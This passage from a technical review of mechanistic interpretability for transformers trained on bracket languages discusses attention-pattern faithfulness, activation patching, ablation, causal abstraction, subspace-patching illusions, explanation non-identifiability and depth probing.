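Conversely, if the balance condition holds and the first layer's vectors for the different openers are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then suitable values and a large enough MLP give optimal predictions.

Once closed pairs cancel, the attention output depends only on the stack and the last token, however long the string is. Dyck-(2, 4) has 31 possible stacks, counting the empty one. The MLP therefore has to distinguish a limited number of vectors and assign the right probabilities to each. The proof uses an MLP with six layers and a width that grows with k²D².

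Uniform attention is the simplest case. If the key matrix is zero, every token gets the same score, the ratio within every pair is 1, and each closer needs a value vector that is the exact negative of its opener's. Write $v_{(,1}$ for the value of a round opener at depth 1, and $s$ for the value of the start token. After `([{}`, a uniform head returns

$$\frac{s+v_{(,1}+v_{[,2}+v_{\{,3}-v_{\{,3}}{5}=\frac{s+v_{(,1}+v_{[,2}}{5}.$$

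This vector contains the whole stack, with a round bracket at depth 1 and a square one at depth 2. The vector at the last position supplies the current depth, 2, so the MLP can identify the square bracket as the one to close. Without the depth labels, `([` and `[(` would produce the same sum.

The first layer can also compute those depths by uniform averaging, so Wen and colleagues conclude that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate Dyck-(k, D). It needs the causal mask and a start token, but no position encoding. Without the start token, the first layer would return the same average for `(` as for `((`, and the model couldn't tell depth 1 from depth 2.

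In a stack-like model, attention selects the top of the stack and the MLP converts it into a prediction. The uniform model can make identical predictions, but its attention passes every open bracket to the MLP at once, and the MLP selects the right one. A heatmap of the uniform model's attention shows nothing about brackets, although the head still does an essential part of the computation through its value vectors.

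### Strings of limited length

Training strings have a maximum length, and a trained model can fall slightly short of the optimum, so exact cancellation is unlikely. Wen and colleagues therefore prove an approximate version. If a model is close enough to the optimum on strings of length N, the leftover from a matched pair, relative to what the open brackets contribute, is at most a constant divided by N. The constant depends on how smoothly the MLP responds to its input and on how close the model is to the optimum.

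Suppose each copy of a pair leaves a remainder 1% as large as the stack top's contribution. Ten copies add up to 10%, which the MLP can probably tolerate. Two hundred copies, or 400 brackets, add up to twice the stack top's contribution. So the same head can work well on short strings and fail on long ones, even if its attention looks the same.

The bound also explains why training on short strings only weakly enforces balance. A small leftover hardly affects the training loss, so training does little to remove it, and the error appears only on longer strings.

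### A single weight matrix is no better

A second theorem addresses researchers' attempts to interpret weight matrices one at a time. If a transformer with random weights is sufficiently deep and wide, then with high probability it can be pruned, by setting selected individual weights to zero, to approximate any given smaller transformer.

Such results hold because a large enough collection of random numbers contains a subset that adds up to almost any target. To imitate a connection of strength 0.40, one can keep two random paths with strengths 0.31 and 0.09 and delete the others. Repeating this for every connection reproduces the smaller model.

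Wen and colleagues then apply the theorem to two smaller transformers that compute different functions. One can prune the same random network to approximate either of them, and do so in a way that gives both pruned networks the same weight matrix at a chosen place. The functions differ because of the other matrices, so even someone who knew every entry of the shared matrix could not tell which function the network computes.

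The theorem rules out a general guarantee that individual matrices are informative, but it shows little about models trained in the usual way. The proof gets its networks by deleting weights from a random one, with the deletions chosen for this purpose, and gradient descent doesn't usually produce networks that way. A matrix in a trained model may well be informative, but one has to establish this by looking at the rest of the model.

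### What training produced

The same caution applies to the balance theorem, which permits strange solutions that training might not produce. Wen and colleagues therefore trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2, 4). The models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention patterns varied visibly across random seeds and didn't converge on the stack-like pattern.

To measure the variation, they trained 40 models from different initialisations and ran them on the same input. They then compared the models' attention patterns in pairs by summing the squared differences between the attention weights.

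| Models compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard two-layer models, in two versions | 2.20 and 2.27 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Models with a fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |

The attention patterns of two standard models that solve the same task differ nearly as much as two patterns of random weights. This partly addresses Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to Jain and Wallace, who inserted alternative weights by hand, because here a complete model learned each pattern.

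However, the measure can't distinguish two sharp patterns that disagree at one position from two diffuse patterns that disagree slightly everywhere. If two heads put all their weight on different tokens in a single row, that row alone adds 2 to the total, so a score of 2.2 could come from either case. The score's closeness to 2.85 therefore doesn't show that the individual patterns are random.

The experiment refutes the assumption that a model must develop one recognisable attention pattern to solve the task. Variation between models does not show that attention misrepresents any one of them. Two models may attend differently because they work differently, and each pattern might then be a fair guide to its own model. The stronger claim, that a pattern can mislead us about the model it comes from, rests on the cancellation argument.

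The balance theorem applies to models with a minimal first layer, but training produced the least variety in those models (0.24). Most of the variation in the standard models therefore seems to come from what their first layers pass on, which the theorem doesn't cover. Theory and experiment both show that attention patterns can vary, but they show it for different models.

Wen and colleagues found closer agreement when they tested balance itself. Among models with a minimal first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate on longer strings. They then added a term to the training objective that penalises any change in the model's logits for a training string when a balanced block of nested brackets is placed in front of it. A balanced block leaves the stack as it was, so a correct model should give the same predictions with and without it.

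The penalty reduced balance violations and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. This is better evidence for the theory than the variation scores, because balance violation was derived from the proof and penalising it had the predicted effect. Balance violation combines attention weights with value vectors, so it can't be calculated from heatmaps. In further experiments on prefixes of Dyck strings, however, it did not predict how well the models generalised.

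### Readable patterns can mislead too

Clear structure in an attention heatmap can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues give an example from a different task, copying a sequence, where easily read attention patterns suggest the wrong account of how the model works.

A transformer can have clearly structured attention and still fail the task. Setting its final output matrix to zero leaves all its attention heatmaps unchanged, but every token then gets the same logit whatever the input. A clear pattern is a good source of hypotheses, but testing them requires other evidence.

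### How far the result reaches

The proof makes several assumptions that favour the model and don't hold in real architectures. For example, the exact theorem uses a normalisation that scales even the shortest vector to full length, whereas practical versions add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance before dividing. Under uniform attention, an open bracket's contribution is divided by the length of the prefix. If its value vector has a variance of 1, then after 500 tokens its contribution has a variance of 0.000004, which is less than the constant, and normalisation restores it to only about half of its original size. Larger value vectors would help, but only up to some prefix length.

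The order of normalisation and addition matters more. The theorem's architecture normalises the attention output by itself and then adds the vector already at that position, whereas standard GPT models add first and normalise afterwards. With the standard order, a contribution that has shrunk to a five-hundredth of its size is a small part of a much larger sum, and normalising the sum doesn't restore it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the converse, that balance is sufficient for optimal predictions, fails for the standard order.

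The six-layer MLP is another limitation, since an ordinary transformer's MLP has only two linear maps and might not be able to read the stack from every balanced pattern. This could narrow the range of patterns that work, but closed pairs would still have to cancel, because that argument needs only a continuous MLP.

The trained models were also very small. A larger network can implement at least as many solutions, since it can run a small one and leave its other components idle, and Wen and colleagues extend their sufficiency result to larger models. But this doesn't show whether training would find such solutions at scale. Even among small models, size alone doesn't determine which solution training finds, since the two-layer, one-head models of Sharma and colleagues learned to attend sharply to the stack top.

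The most important limit on the paper's claim of uninterpretability is that it applies to what the title calls myopic methods, which examine one part of a network in isolation. Wen and colleagues state that a circuit-level analysis of a particular trained model is still possible. In the worked example, multiplying each weight by its value vector is enough to expose the cancellation, since the closed pair's contributions become $0.6\mathbf b$ and $-0.6\mathbf b$. The result is an argument for including the values, the normalisation and the MLP in an explanation.

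### Sharp lookup without a position encoding

The uniform-attention model can generate nested brackets without a position encoding, but it needs a wide network. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (Hayakawa and Sato, 2024) constructs a much narrower model that also has no position encoding. This model has three layers, its width grows only with log k, and it handles any nesting depth.

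The first layer uses the start token and the causal mask to create its own position signal. The other two layers compute depth and use it to look up the valid closing bracket, so the last layer should have a sharp attention pattern. This is similar to Yao and colleagues' construction.

There are now two proofs that transformers can produce the correct probabilities for nested brackets without a position encoding, one using attention that shows no structure and one using attention that singles out a position. The difference in width may help explain when each pattern appears. From Dyck-(2, 4), the language Wen and colleagues used, to Dyck-(20, 10), on which Sharma and colleagues trained their base models, k²D² rises from 64 to 40,000, while the base-2 logarithm of k rises only from 1 to about 4.3.

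One could therefore conjecture that lookup needs less width than uniform attention as the language grows, and that models trained on richer languages are more likely to develop stack-like heads. The evidence is thin because the widths are upper bounds from particular constructions, and a better uniform-attention construction might need far less. The two sets of trained models also differ in other ways.

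Hayakawa and Sato also build a classifier that has five layers regardless of nesting depth. It computes both the depth and the depth plus one, which lets each closer attend to its partner, as in Yao and colleagues' classifier, and check that the types match.

The paper also considers models without a start token. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so an averaging head returns that token's vector unchanged. If all token vectors have the same length and the second token differs from the first, every later average is shorter, because averaging different vectors of equal length shortens the result. The model can use this difference to recognise the beginning of the string. If the first two tokens are identical, the second average is as long as the first and the method fails. The guarantees are therefore weaker. They cover a seven-layer generator for strings whose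 first two tokens differ, and a nine-layer classifier that is correct with probability at least 1 − 1/k.

Hayakawa and Sato trained models on strings of up to 700 tokens with eight bracket types, with and without a position encoding and with and without a start token. Models with a position encoding were more accurate at training lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply on strings of 701 to 840 tokens, while the accuracy of models without one dropped only a little. The start token made no noticeable difference.

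This last result seems to contradict Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose transformers generalised badly without a start symbol. Different scoring methods may explain part of the gap. Hayakawa and Sato measured the probability of the correct closing bracket relative to all closing brackets, which is meaningful only where some bracket is open. Ebrahimi and colleagues also required the right answer when the stack was empty, where a start symbol matters most. Because the experiments measured accuracy, not attention, they don't show whether the trained models perform the lookup in the proof.

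The proof also depends on numbers of unlimited precision and on an unusual placement of normalisation, inside the MLP after its first linear map. To test whether this placement is practical, Hayakawa and Sato trained language models with 124 million parameters on ordinary text. On WikiText-103, their version reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 19.17, against 19.11 and 19.44 for the two common placements. On OpenWebText, it reached 21.32, slightly worse than their 20.82 and 20.83. Each figure comes from a single run. The unusual placement therefore doesn't seem to make a model much worse, but these results don't show whether models with the standard placement could use the same algorithm.

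### Can an unfaithful pattern still be informative?

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reply more directly to the sceptical view in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They accept that a model may not need its attention pattern, but ask whether researchers can still use the pattern to tell which rule the model has learned.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings with one bracket type. The training strings were either balanced or had unequal numbers of openers and closers, so a model could classify them correctly either by checking for proper nesting or by comparing the two totals. Strings such as `)(` separate these rules, because the totals agree but the brackets don't nest. No such string appeared in training, and models with at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training disagreed about them. Some followed the nesting rule, some followed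 the counting rule, and a few one-layer models judged these strings by their first bracket.

Li and colleagues then looked at attention from the end-of-string token, where the model gives its answer, using only familiar kinds of strings. Some heads distinguished positions where the closers up to that point outnumbered the openers, which means the string is badly nested, from all other positions. Among both two-layer and three-layer models, those with at least one such head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

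Next, they forced every head in the trained models to attend uniformly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, consistent with the claim that the task doesn't require structured attention. This isn't very surprising with one bracket type, since counting is enough and uniform heads can count. The effects on the new strings were much larger, with accuracy rising in some cases and falling in others.

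Some heads consistently gave more attention to the violations, and models with these heads became worse at rejecting the new strings when Li and colleagues made attention uniform. Other heads switched between attending more to violations and more to non-violations, depending on whether closers outnumbered openers at the end of the string. Models with these switching heads became better at rejecting the new strings when attention was made uniform. The switching heads had been just as good a sign that a model followed the nesting rule, even though their attention interfered with following it. The results were similar when Li and colleagues changed one head at a time or replaced a head's attention with an average.

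Li and colleagues suggest that the switching heads may be by-products of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, an attention pattern can be evidence of what a model has learned without being part of how the model applies it. Establishing the link between the attention pattern and the learned rule required a population of 270 models and two candidate rules known in advance. The same heatmap would be much harder to interpret for a single model without such a population.

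The experiment also makes it less safe to infer from uniform attention that the patterns don't matter. The intervention reduced accuracy only slightly on familiar strings, but it changed the models' answers on strings where the two rules disagree. Across models, its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues propose that other components compensate for the missing pattern on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

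## How do causal interventions work, and when do they mislead?

Li and colleagues had to change the attention weights and check the answers to learn that the switching heads interfered with the nesting rule. Other interventions remove a component's output or copy activations from one run into another.

The examples below use an idealised two-layer model with one head per layer and illustrative numbers. Like Yao and colleagues' construction, the model computes depth in the first layer and looks up the top of the stack in the second. Its input is `([{}`, so the top of the stack is `[` and the next closing bracket must be `]`. The logit difference, here the logit of `]` minus the logit of `}`, is 4.

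### Removing information

Attention knockout blocks a single attention edge. Suppose that at the last token, `}`, the second-layer head gives `[` a score of 5 and the other three tokens scores of 0, ignoring the start token. Softmax then gives `[` a weight of 0.98 and each of the others about 0.007. To block the edge, a researcher sets the score of `[` to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Setting the score to 0 would still leave `[` with a quarter of the weight.

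Blocking `[` raises the other three attention weights to a third each, about fifty times their usual size. If the model then fails, the cause could be the missing bracket or the extra input from the other tokens. Sharma and colleagues therefore also block randomly chosen edges, to check whether blocking any edge does the same damage. This control is useful but not closely matched, since blocking `(` shifts less than 1% of the weight while blocking `[` shifts 98%. A better-controlled test would leave the weights alone and change only the value vector that the head reads from `[`.

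Ablation replaces a component's whole output. Suppose an attention head's output has one slot each for round, square and curly brackets, and later components add the value in each slot to the logit of the matching closing bracket.

| Replacement | Head output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 4, 0) | 4 |
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean over many strings | (1.3, 1.3, 1.3) | 0 |
| Output from a string with `{` on top of the stack | (0, 0, 4) | −4 |

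Zero and mean ablation delete the bracket type, while resample ablation, in the last row, inserts a wrong one. Zero and mean ablation agree here only because the head writes nothing else. If the head also wrote a constant 5 into a fourth slot, and the MLP needed that constant to work, zero ablation would disable the MLP on every string, while mean ablation would leave the constant in place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value.

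A researcher can also remove part of a vector and keep the rest. Sharma and colleagues fit a probe for a variable such as depth, find the directions in the residual stream that the probe relies on, and compute

$$h'=h-\alpha Ph.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, and the matrix $P$ keeps only the part of $h$ along those directions. Suppose $h$ is (2, 7) and the probe reads depth from the first number. Then $Ph$ is (2, 0), and α = 1 gives (0, 7). With α = 0.5, the first number falls by half to 1, and with α = 1.5 it overshoots zero to −1. As a control, Sharma and colleagues remove the same number of randomly chosen directions.

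With α = 1, the first number is 0 for every string, so it no longer distinguishes one depth from another. But if the model represents depth 2 as 2, 0 is its code for an empty stack, and the removal inserts a false depth instead of hiding the true one. Replacing the number with its average over many strings would be less misleading. A removal that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may read depth from directions the probe didn't find.

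### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in a chosen way. For example, the clean prefix could be `([{}` and the corrupted one `({{}`. Only the second token differs, which changes the correct next closing bracket from `]` to `}`.

1. Run the model on the clean prefix and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prefix. The logit difference is now −4.
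3. Run it on the corrupted prefix again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Check whether `]` returns, then repeat for other activations.

| Clean activation copied into the corrupted run | Logit difference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the second token, before the second layer | 4 | The head now reads `[` there |
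| Residual stream at the last token, before the second layer | −4 | It contains `}` and depth 2 in both runs |
| Output of the second-layer head at the last token | 4 | The head has fetched the type of `[` |
| Residual stream at the second token, after the second layer's attention | −4 | No later component reads this position |

The results show how the bracket type moves from the second token to the last, and which head moves it. However, in any two-layer model, copying the entire residual stream at the last token after the second layer's attention is guaranteed to restore the clean output, because everything that follows depends only on that vector. Sharma and colleagues point this out about their own patching results. The informative comparison is with the same copy made one step earlier.

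Patching detects only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. The depth is 2 after both prefixes, so copying the depth signal from one run to the other changes nothing, even though the lookup depends on it. Pairs of prefixes that differ in other variables can reveal the components that handle those variables.

| Clean prefix | Corrupted prefix | What differs |
|---|---|---|
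| `([{}` | `({{}` | type of the stack top |
| `([{}` | `{[{}` | type of the open bracket below the stack top |
| `([{}` | `([()` | type of the closed pair |
| `([{}{}` | `{}([{}` | position of the stack top, with the same type and depth |

In the last three pairs, the correct next closer is `]` for both prefixes, so the predicted closer can't show the patch's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that internal quantities can be used to measure it instead. For the last pair, one such quantity could be the head's attention to the second token.

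An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed activation, whereas path patching limits the change to one route. In the idealised model, the depth signal at the last token goes to the second-layer head, which uses it to find the stack top, and to the second MLP, which uses it to determine whether another opener is legal. To separate the two routes, a researcher can store the signal from `(){}`, where the depth is 0, and run the model on `([{}`. If only the head receives the stored signal, it finds the start token instead of `[`, and the model no longer predicts `]`. If only the MLP receives it, the model still predicts `]`. An ordinary patch would also stop the model from predicting `]`, but it wouldn't show which route was responsible.

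### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising, and stress that they can give very different results. Ablation and attention knockout also test necessity, since they damage a run that would otherwise succeed.

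Suppose the MLP receives signals from two heads, A and B, and the corrupted prompt disrupts both. In one model, the MLP needs both the bracket type from A and a signal from B that a bracket is still open. In another, both heads supply the type and the MLP needs only one of them.

| Patch | Both heads needed | Either head enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output of A into the corrupted run | no effect | answer returns |
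| Corrupted output of A into the clean run | answer lost | no effect |

A researcher who patched single heads in only one direction would overlook A in one of the two models.

Sufficiency also doesn't show that a component produces the answer alone. Patching in the second-layer head's output is enough to restore `]`, but the head computed that output in the clean run, where the correct depth and bracket were available. A successful patch therefore identifies a set of points through which the relevant information passes, but not the earlier components that produced it.

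### Swapping a variable

Patching can locate information before anyone has an exact hypothesis about what it is, but causal abstraction requires one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents this approach as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, assigns each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a run on a different input.

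Suppose the algorithm for Dyck-(3, 3) has two variables, the type of the bracket on top of the stack and the depth, which together determine the legal next tokens. A researcher hypothesizes that the second-layer head's output carries only the type. To test this, the researcher runs the model on `([{}` and replaces the head's output with its output from `([{`.

| Case | Stack top | Depth | Legal next tokens |
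|---|---|---|---|
| `([{}` | `[` | 2 | any opener, or `]` |
| `([{` | `{` | 3 | only `}` |
| `([{}` with the stack top from `([{` | `{` | 2 | any opener, or `}` |

The last row shows the predicted set of tokens, which neither prefix produces without an intervention. If the network allows only `}` after the intervention, the head's output must also have carried information about depth, and the hypothesis is wrong. A researcher who checked only whether `}` had replaced `]` would miss this.

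Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A score of 100% means the algorithm describes the network correctly under the interventions tested, while a lower score measures how closely it approximates the network. Geiger and colleagues show that path patching, ablation and causal scrubbing (which tests a whole explanation at once) fit into the same framework.

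### Activations that never occur in normal use

An intervention can put a model into a state that no input would produce. The mean-ablated output above contained equal amounts of all three bracket types, although the bracket at the top of the stack has only one type. Later components may respond to such a vector in ways that have little to do with their normal function, so the resulting errors may come more from the unfamiliar vector than from the missing information.

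Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt cause abnormal behaviour of this kind. They recommend replacing tokens, as in the swap of `[` for `{`. An older method adds random noise to the token vectors, and its results depend heavily on how much is added. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than an influential early study used, the model can still recover the right answer.

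Token replacement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Every activation in a patched run may come from a real string, but the combination can still be new. In the path-patching example, the head received a depth of 0 while the MLP received a depth of 2, which never happens on a real string.

### Metrics and replacement values

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, but it can still show a false recovery. In the corrupted run it is −4. A patch that breaks the model and makes all closers equally probable raises it to 0, which looks like half of a full recovery. Checking the two logits separately exposes this, because the logit of `]` may not have risen.

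Probabilities distort the size of an effect. If we consider only `]` and `}`, increasing the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of `]` from 27% to 73%, while increasing it from 4 to 6 raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%. A component that adds 2 therefore looks crucial in one run and negligible in the other. With accuracy, one component can appear responsible for the whole effect because it moves the right answer into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous metrics for finding components, and accept accuracy for confirming a finished circuit. They also advise calculating several metrics, which takes little compute compared with running the model.

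The replacement value can matter just as much. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons in pretrained language models. The two methods can disagree and both be right, because they test different things. For example, a head that supplied only a constant would look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under resampling.

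Scores for whole circuits have the same problem. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Researchers therefore need to describe the ablation when they report a score, and similar scores across several replacement values are stronger evidence than a score from only one.

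### Redundant components

Redundant components hide each other's effects. If two heads each add 4 to the logit difference, ablating either one leaves a difference of 4 and the model still predicts `]`, so both heads look unnecessary when measured by accuracy.

Some components actively compensate when another is ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an example from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, on indirect object identification. In this task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model must predict "Mary". When researchers ablate a head that normally copies the right name, a backup head that was contributing little takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups replace about 70% of the lost effect, so a head that contributed 4 would appear to contribute only 1.2.

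*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) calls this overdetermination, a philosophical term for cases with several independently sufficient causes. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run can reveal redundant heads, since each one can restore the answer. Ablating heads in groups can also help, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A model with 144 components, like Pythia-1B, has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

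Removing heads that work against the right answer improves performance, so a proposed circuit that leaves them out can match or beat the full model while describing only part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as unsolved. One proposal is to use KL divergence to compare all the output probabilities with the full model's. This penalises changes in either direction, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task.

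### Directions that activate dormant routes

Patching a whole component may be too coarse, since one vector can contain both the bracket type and the depth. Researchers therefore also patch single directions in a vector. A common way to find one is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust a direction until patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. For a direction $v$ of length one, the patched vector is

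$$h_{\text{patched}}=h+\left(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h\right)v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use that direction in normal runs. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero in normal runs, though changing it would change the output.

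If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This makes the direction appear to carry the input to the output, but the third number does that in every normal run. The patch works because the first number differs between the two runs, and patching along this direction transfers some of that difference to the second number, which is normally inactive but affects the output. A bracket model could have similar directions, and patching them could turn `]` into `}` by a route the model never normally uses.

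Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the patch should make the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. They measured the percentage of the logit difference between the two names that each patch removed. At 100%, the logits are equal, and above that the wrong name's logit is higher.

| Location | Everything patched | One learned direction | The same direction without the part that later weights ignore |
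|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in the ninth layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after the ninth layer | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, and the small effect it had was the opposite of what was expected. Yet one direction inside the MLP seemed to carry nearly half of the signal. Most of this apparent contribution disappeared when the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore was removed. The same check made little difference in the residual stream. MLPs can have many such misleading directions. In GPT-2 small, for example, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space have no effect on its output.

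Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They apply the check to the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. When they remove the part that the output weights ignore, patching the third number raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so a faithful direction would fail the check.

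However, removing that part also shortens the vector, and this calculation doesn't rescale it. When the vector is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, the direction moves the output all the way to 5 and passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the arithmetic shows that it weakens the objection. This result doesn't vindicate the check either, since the misleading direction also passes after rescaling. The toy network has only one output, so the part of any direction that affects the output always points the same way. The example therefore can't settle whether the check works in larger models.

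Their other objections don't depend on this calculation. Activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a useful representation may well include some of that variation. They also note that the GPT-2 patches in MLP layers flipped at most 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference by arguing that several components often share a task, so one that consistently shifts half of the difference matters even if it rarely changes the prediction alone.

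The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling a model, whatever pathway it acts through. But patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, and that matters for explaining how a model normally closes brackets.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general test. They prove that the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up, approximately, to the effect of patching the whole. So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the sum is exact. Patching the most effective direction, about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), raises the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source input gives only 5. Patching the remaining directions lowers the output by 4.3.

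Training can select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined the last vector before the output, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, DAS found a direction with three times that effect when its training objective rewarded maximizing the new answer's probability. Across 14 models, training DAS to match the effect of full replacement instead removed most of the excess. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole vector alongside that of any learned direction. By this standard, the effect of even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole vector.

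### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a careful set of interventions may leave several incompatible explanations possible. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to mechanistic explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two methods have different intermediate variables but always give the same answer.

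The network was small enough to test exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that solved the task perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

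As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for brackets. Exclusive or has only four combinations of inputs, so the tests rule out little, whereas a bracket model has to give the right answer on a vast number of strings. Some of the circuits may also differ only in neurons that hardly matter. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to about four. Still, they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. In a bigger network trained on handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers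 alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, as the main remedy, interventions that better distinguish between hypotheses. Interchange interventions do this better than ablations, but two incompatible hypotheses can still both score highly. Researchers should therefore report every explanation that survives testing. They should also run the same analysis on a network with random weights to check whether it appears to reveal a mechanism there too.

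*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Replacing the example inputs with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method with stability guarantees to address this.

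A circuit found in one network can't be assumed to represent others, even when they perform equally well. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of units that could carry the answer from one run to another in more than 90% of swaps contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Similarly, one of Sharma and colleagues' bracket models relied on the first layer, while the others used the second. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first finding it.

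With brackets, researchers know some of the rival algorithms in advance and can choose interventions that distinguish them. Two such algorithms are stack-like lookup and Wen and colleagues' uniform attention. If a researcher blocks attention from the last token of `([{}` to `[`, both models stop predicting `]`, because the lookup model can't read `[` and the uniform model's sum no longer contains the bracket at depth 2. Blocking attention to `{` is more informative. The lookup model gives `{` almost no weight, so little changes. In the uniform model, the value of `}` is no longer cancelled, so the MLP receives a leftover term that doesn't occur in normal use. The MLP might still predict `]` despite that term, so a researcher would need to compare the head's output before and after the intervention as well as the predicted bracket.

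## Does the model use the variables that can be read from it?

A probe may recover depth from a bracket model even if the model doesn't need depth to make its predictions. To test whether models need it, two recent experiments removed the directions that a depth probe relies on. Accuracy collapsed in one set of models and didn't change in the other. However, the models had different tasks, and both probes read the network after its last attention layer, where a model may no longer need everything it has computed.

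### Depth in models that only count

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, used only probes to look for depth. They trained one-layer transformers on strings with one bracket type and on Shuffle-k languages, which interleave k separately balanced strings, each with its own bracket type. Pairs may cross, so `([)]` belongs to Shuffle-2 although it isn't a Dyck string. A model of these languages needs a count of open brackets for each type, but doesn't need to track which bracket opened last, because a closer is legal whenever the count for its type is above zero.

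Tiwari and colleagues treated each count as the depth of a separate stack and trained probes to predict it from the hidden state at each token. They compared each probe with a control probe trained on scrambled labels. The gap in accuracy, called selectivity, was 49 percentage points with one bracket type, and 69, 84 and 86 points for individual stacks in Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. The hidden states therefore contain the depths. Tiwari and colleagues ran no causal tests and explicitly leave open whether the models use this information. This caution is justified, since Ji and colleagues could decode depth even from Pythia-1B with random initial weights.

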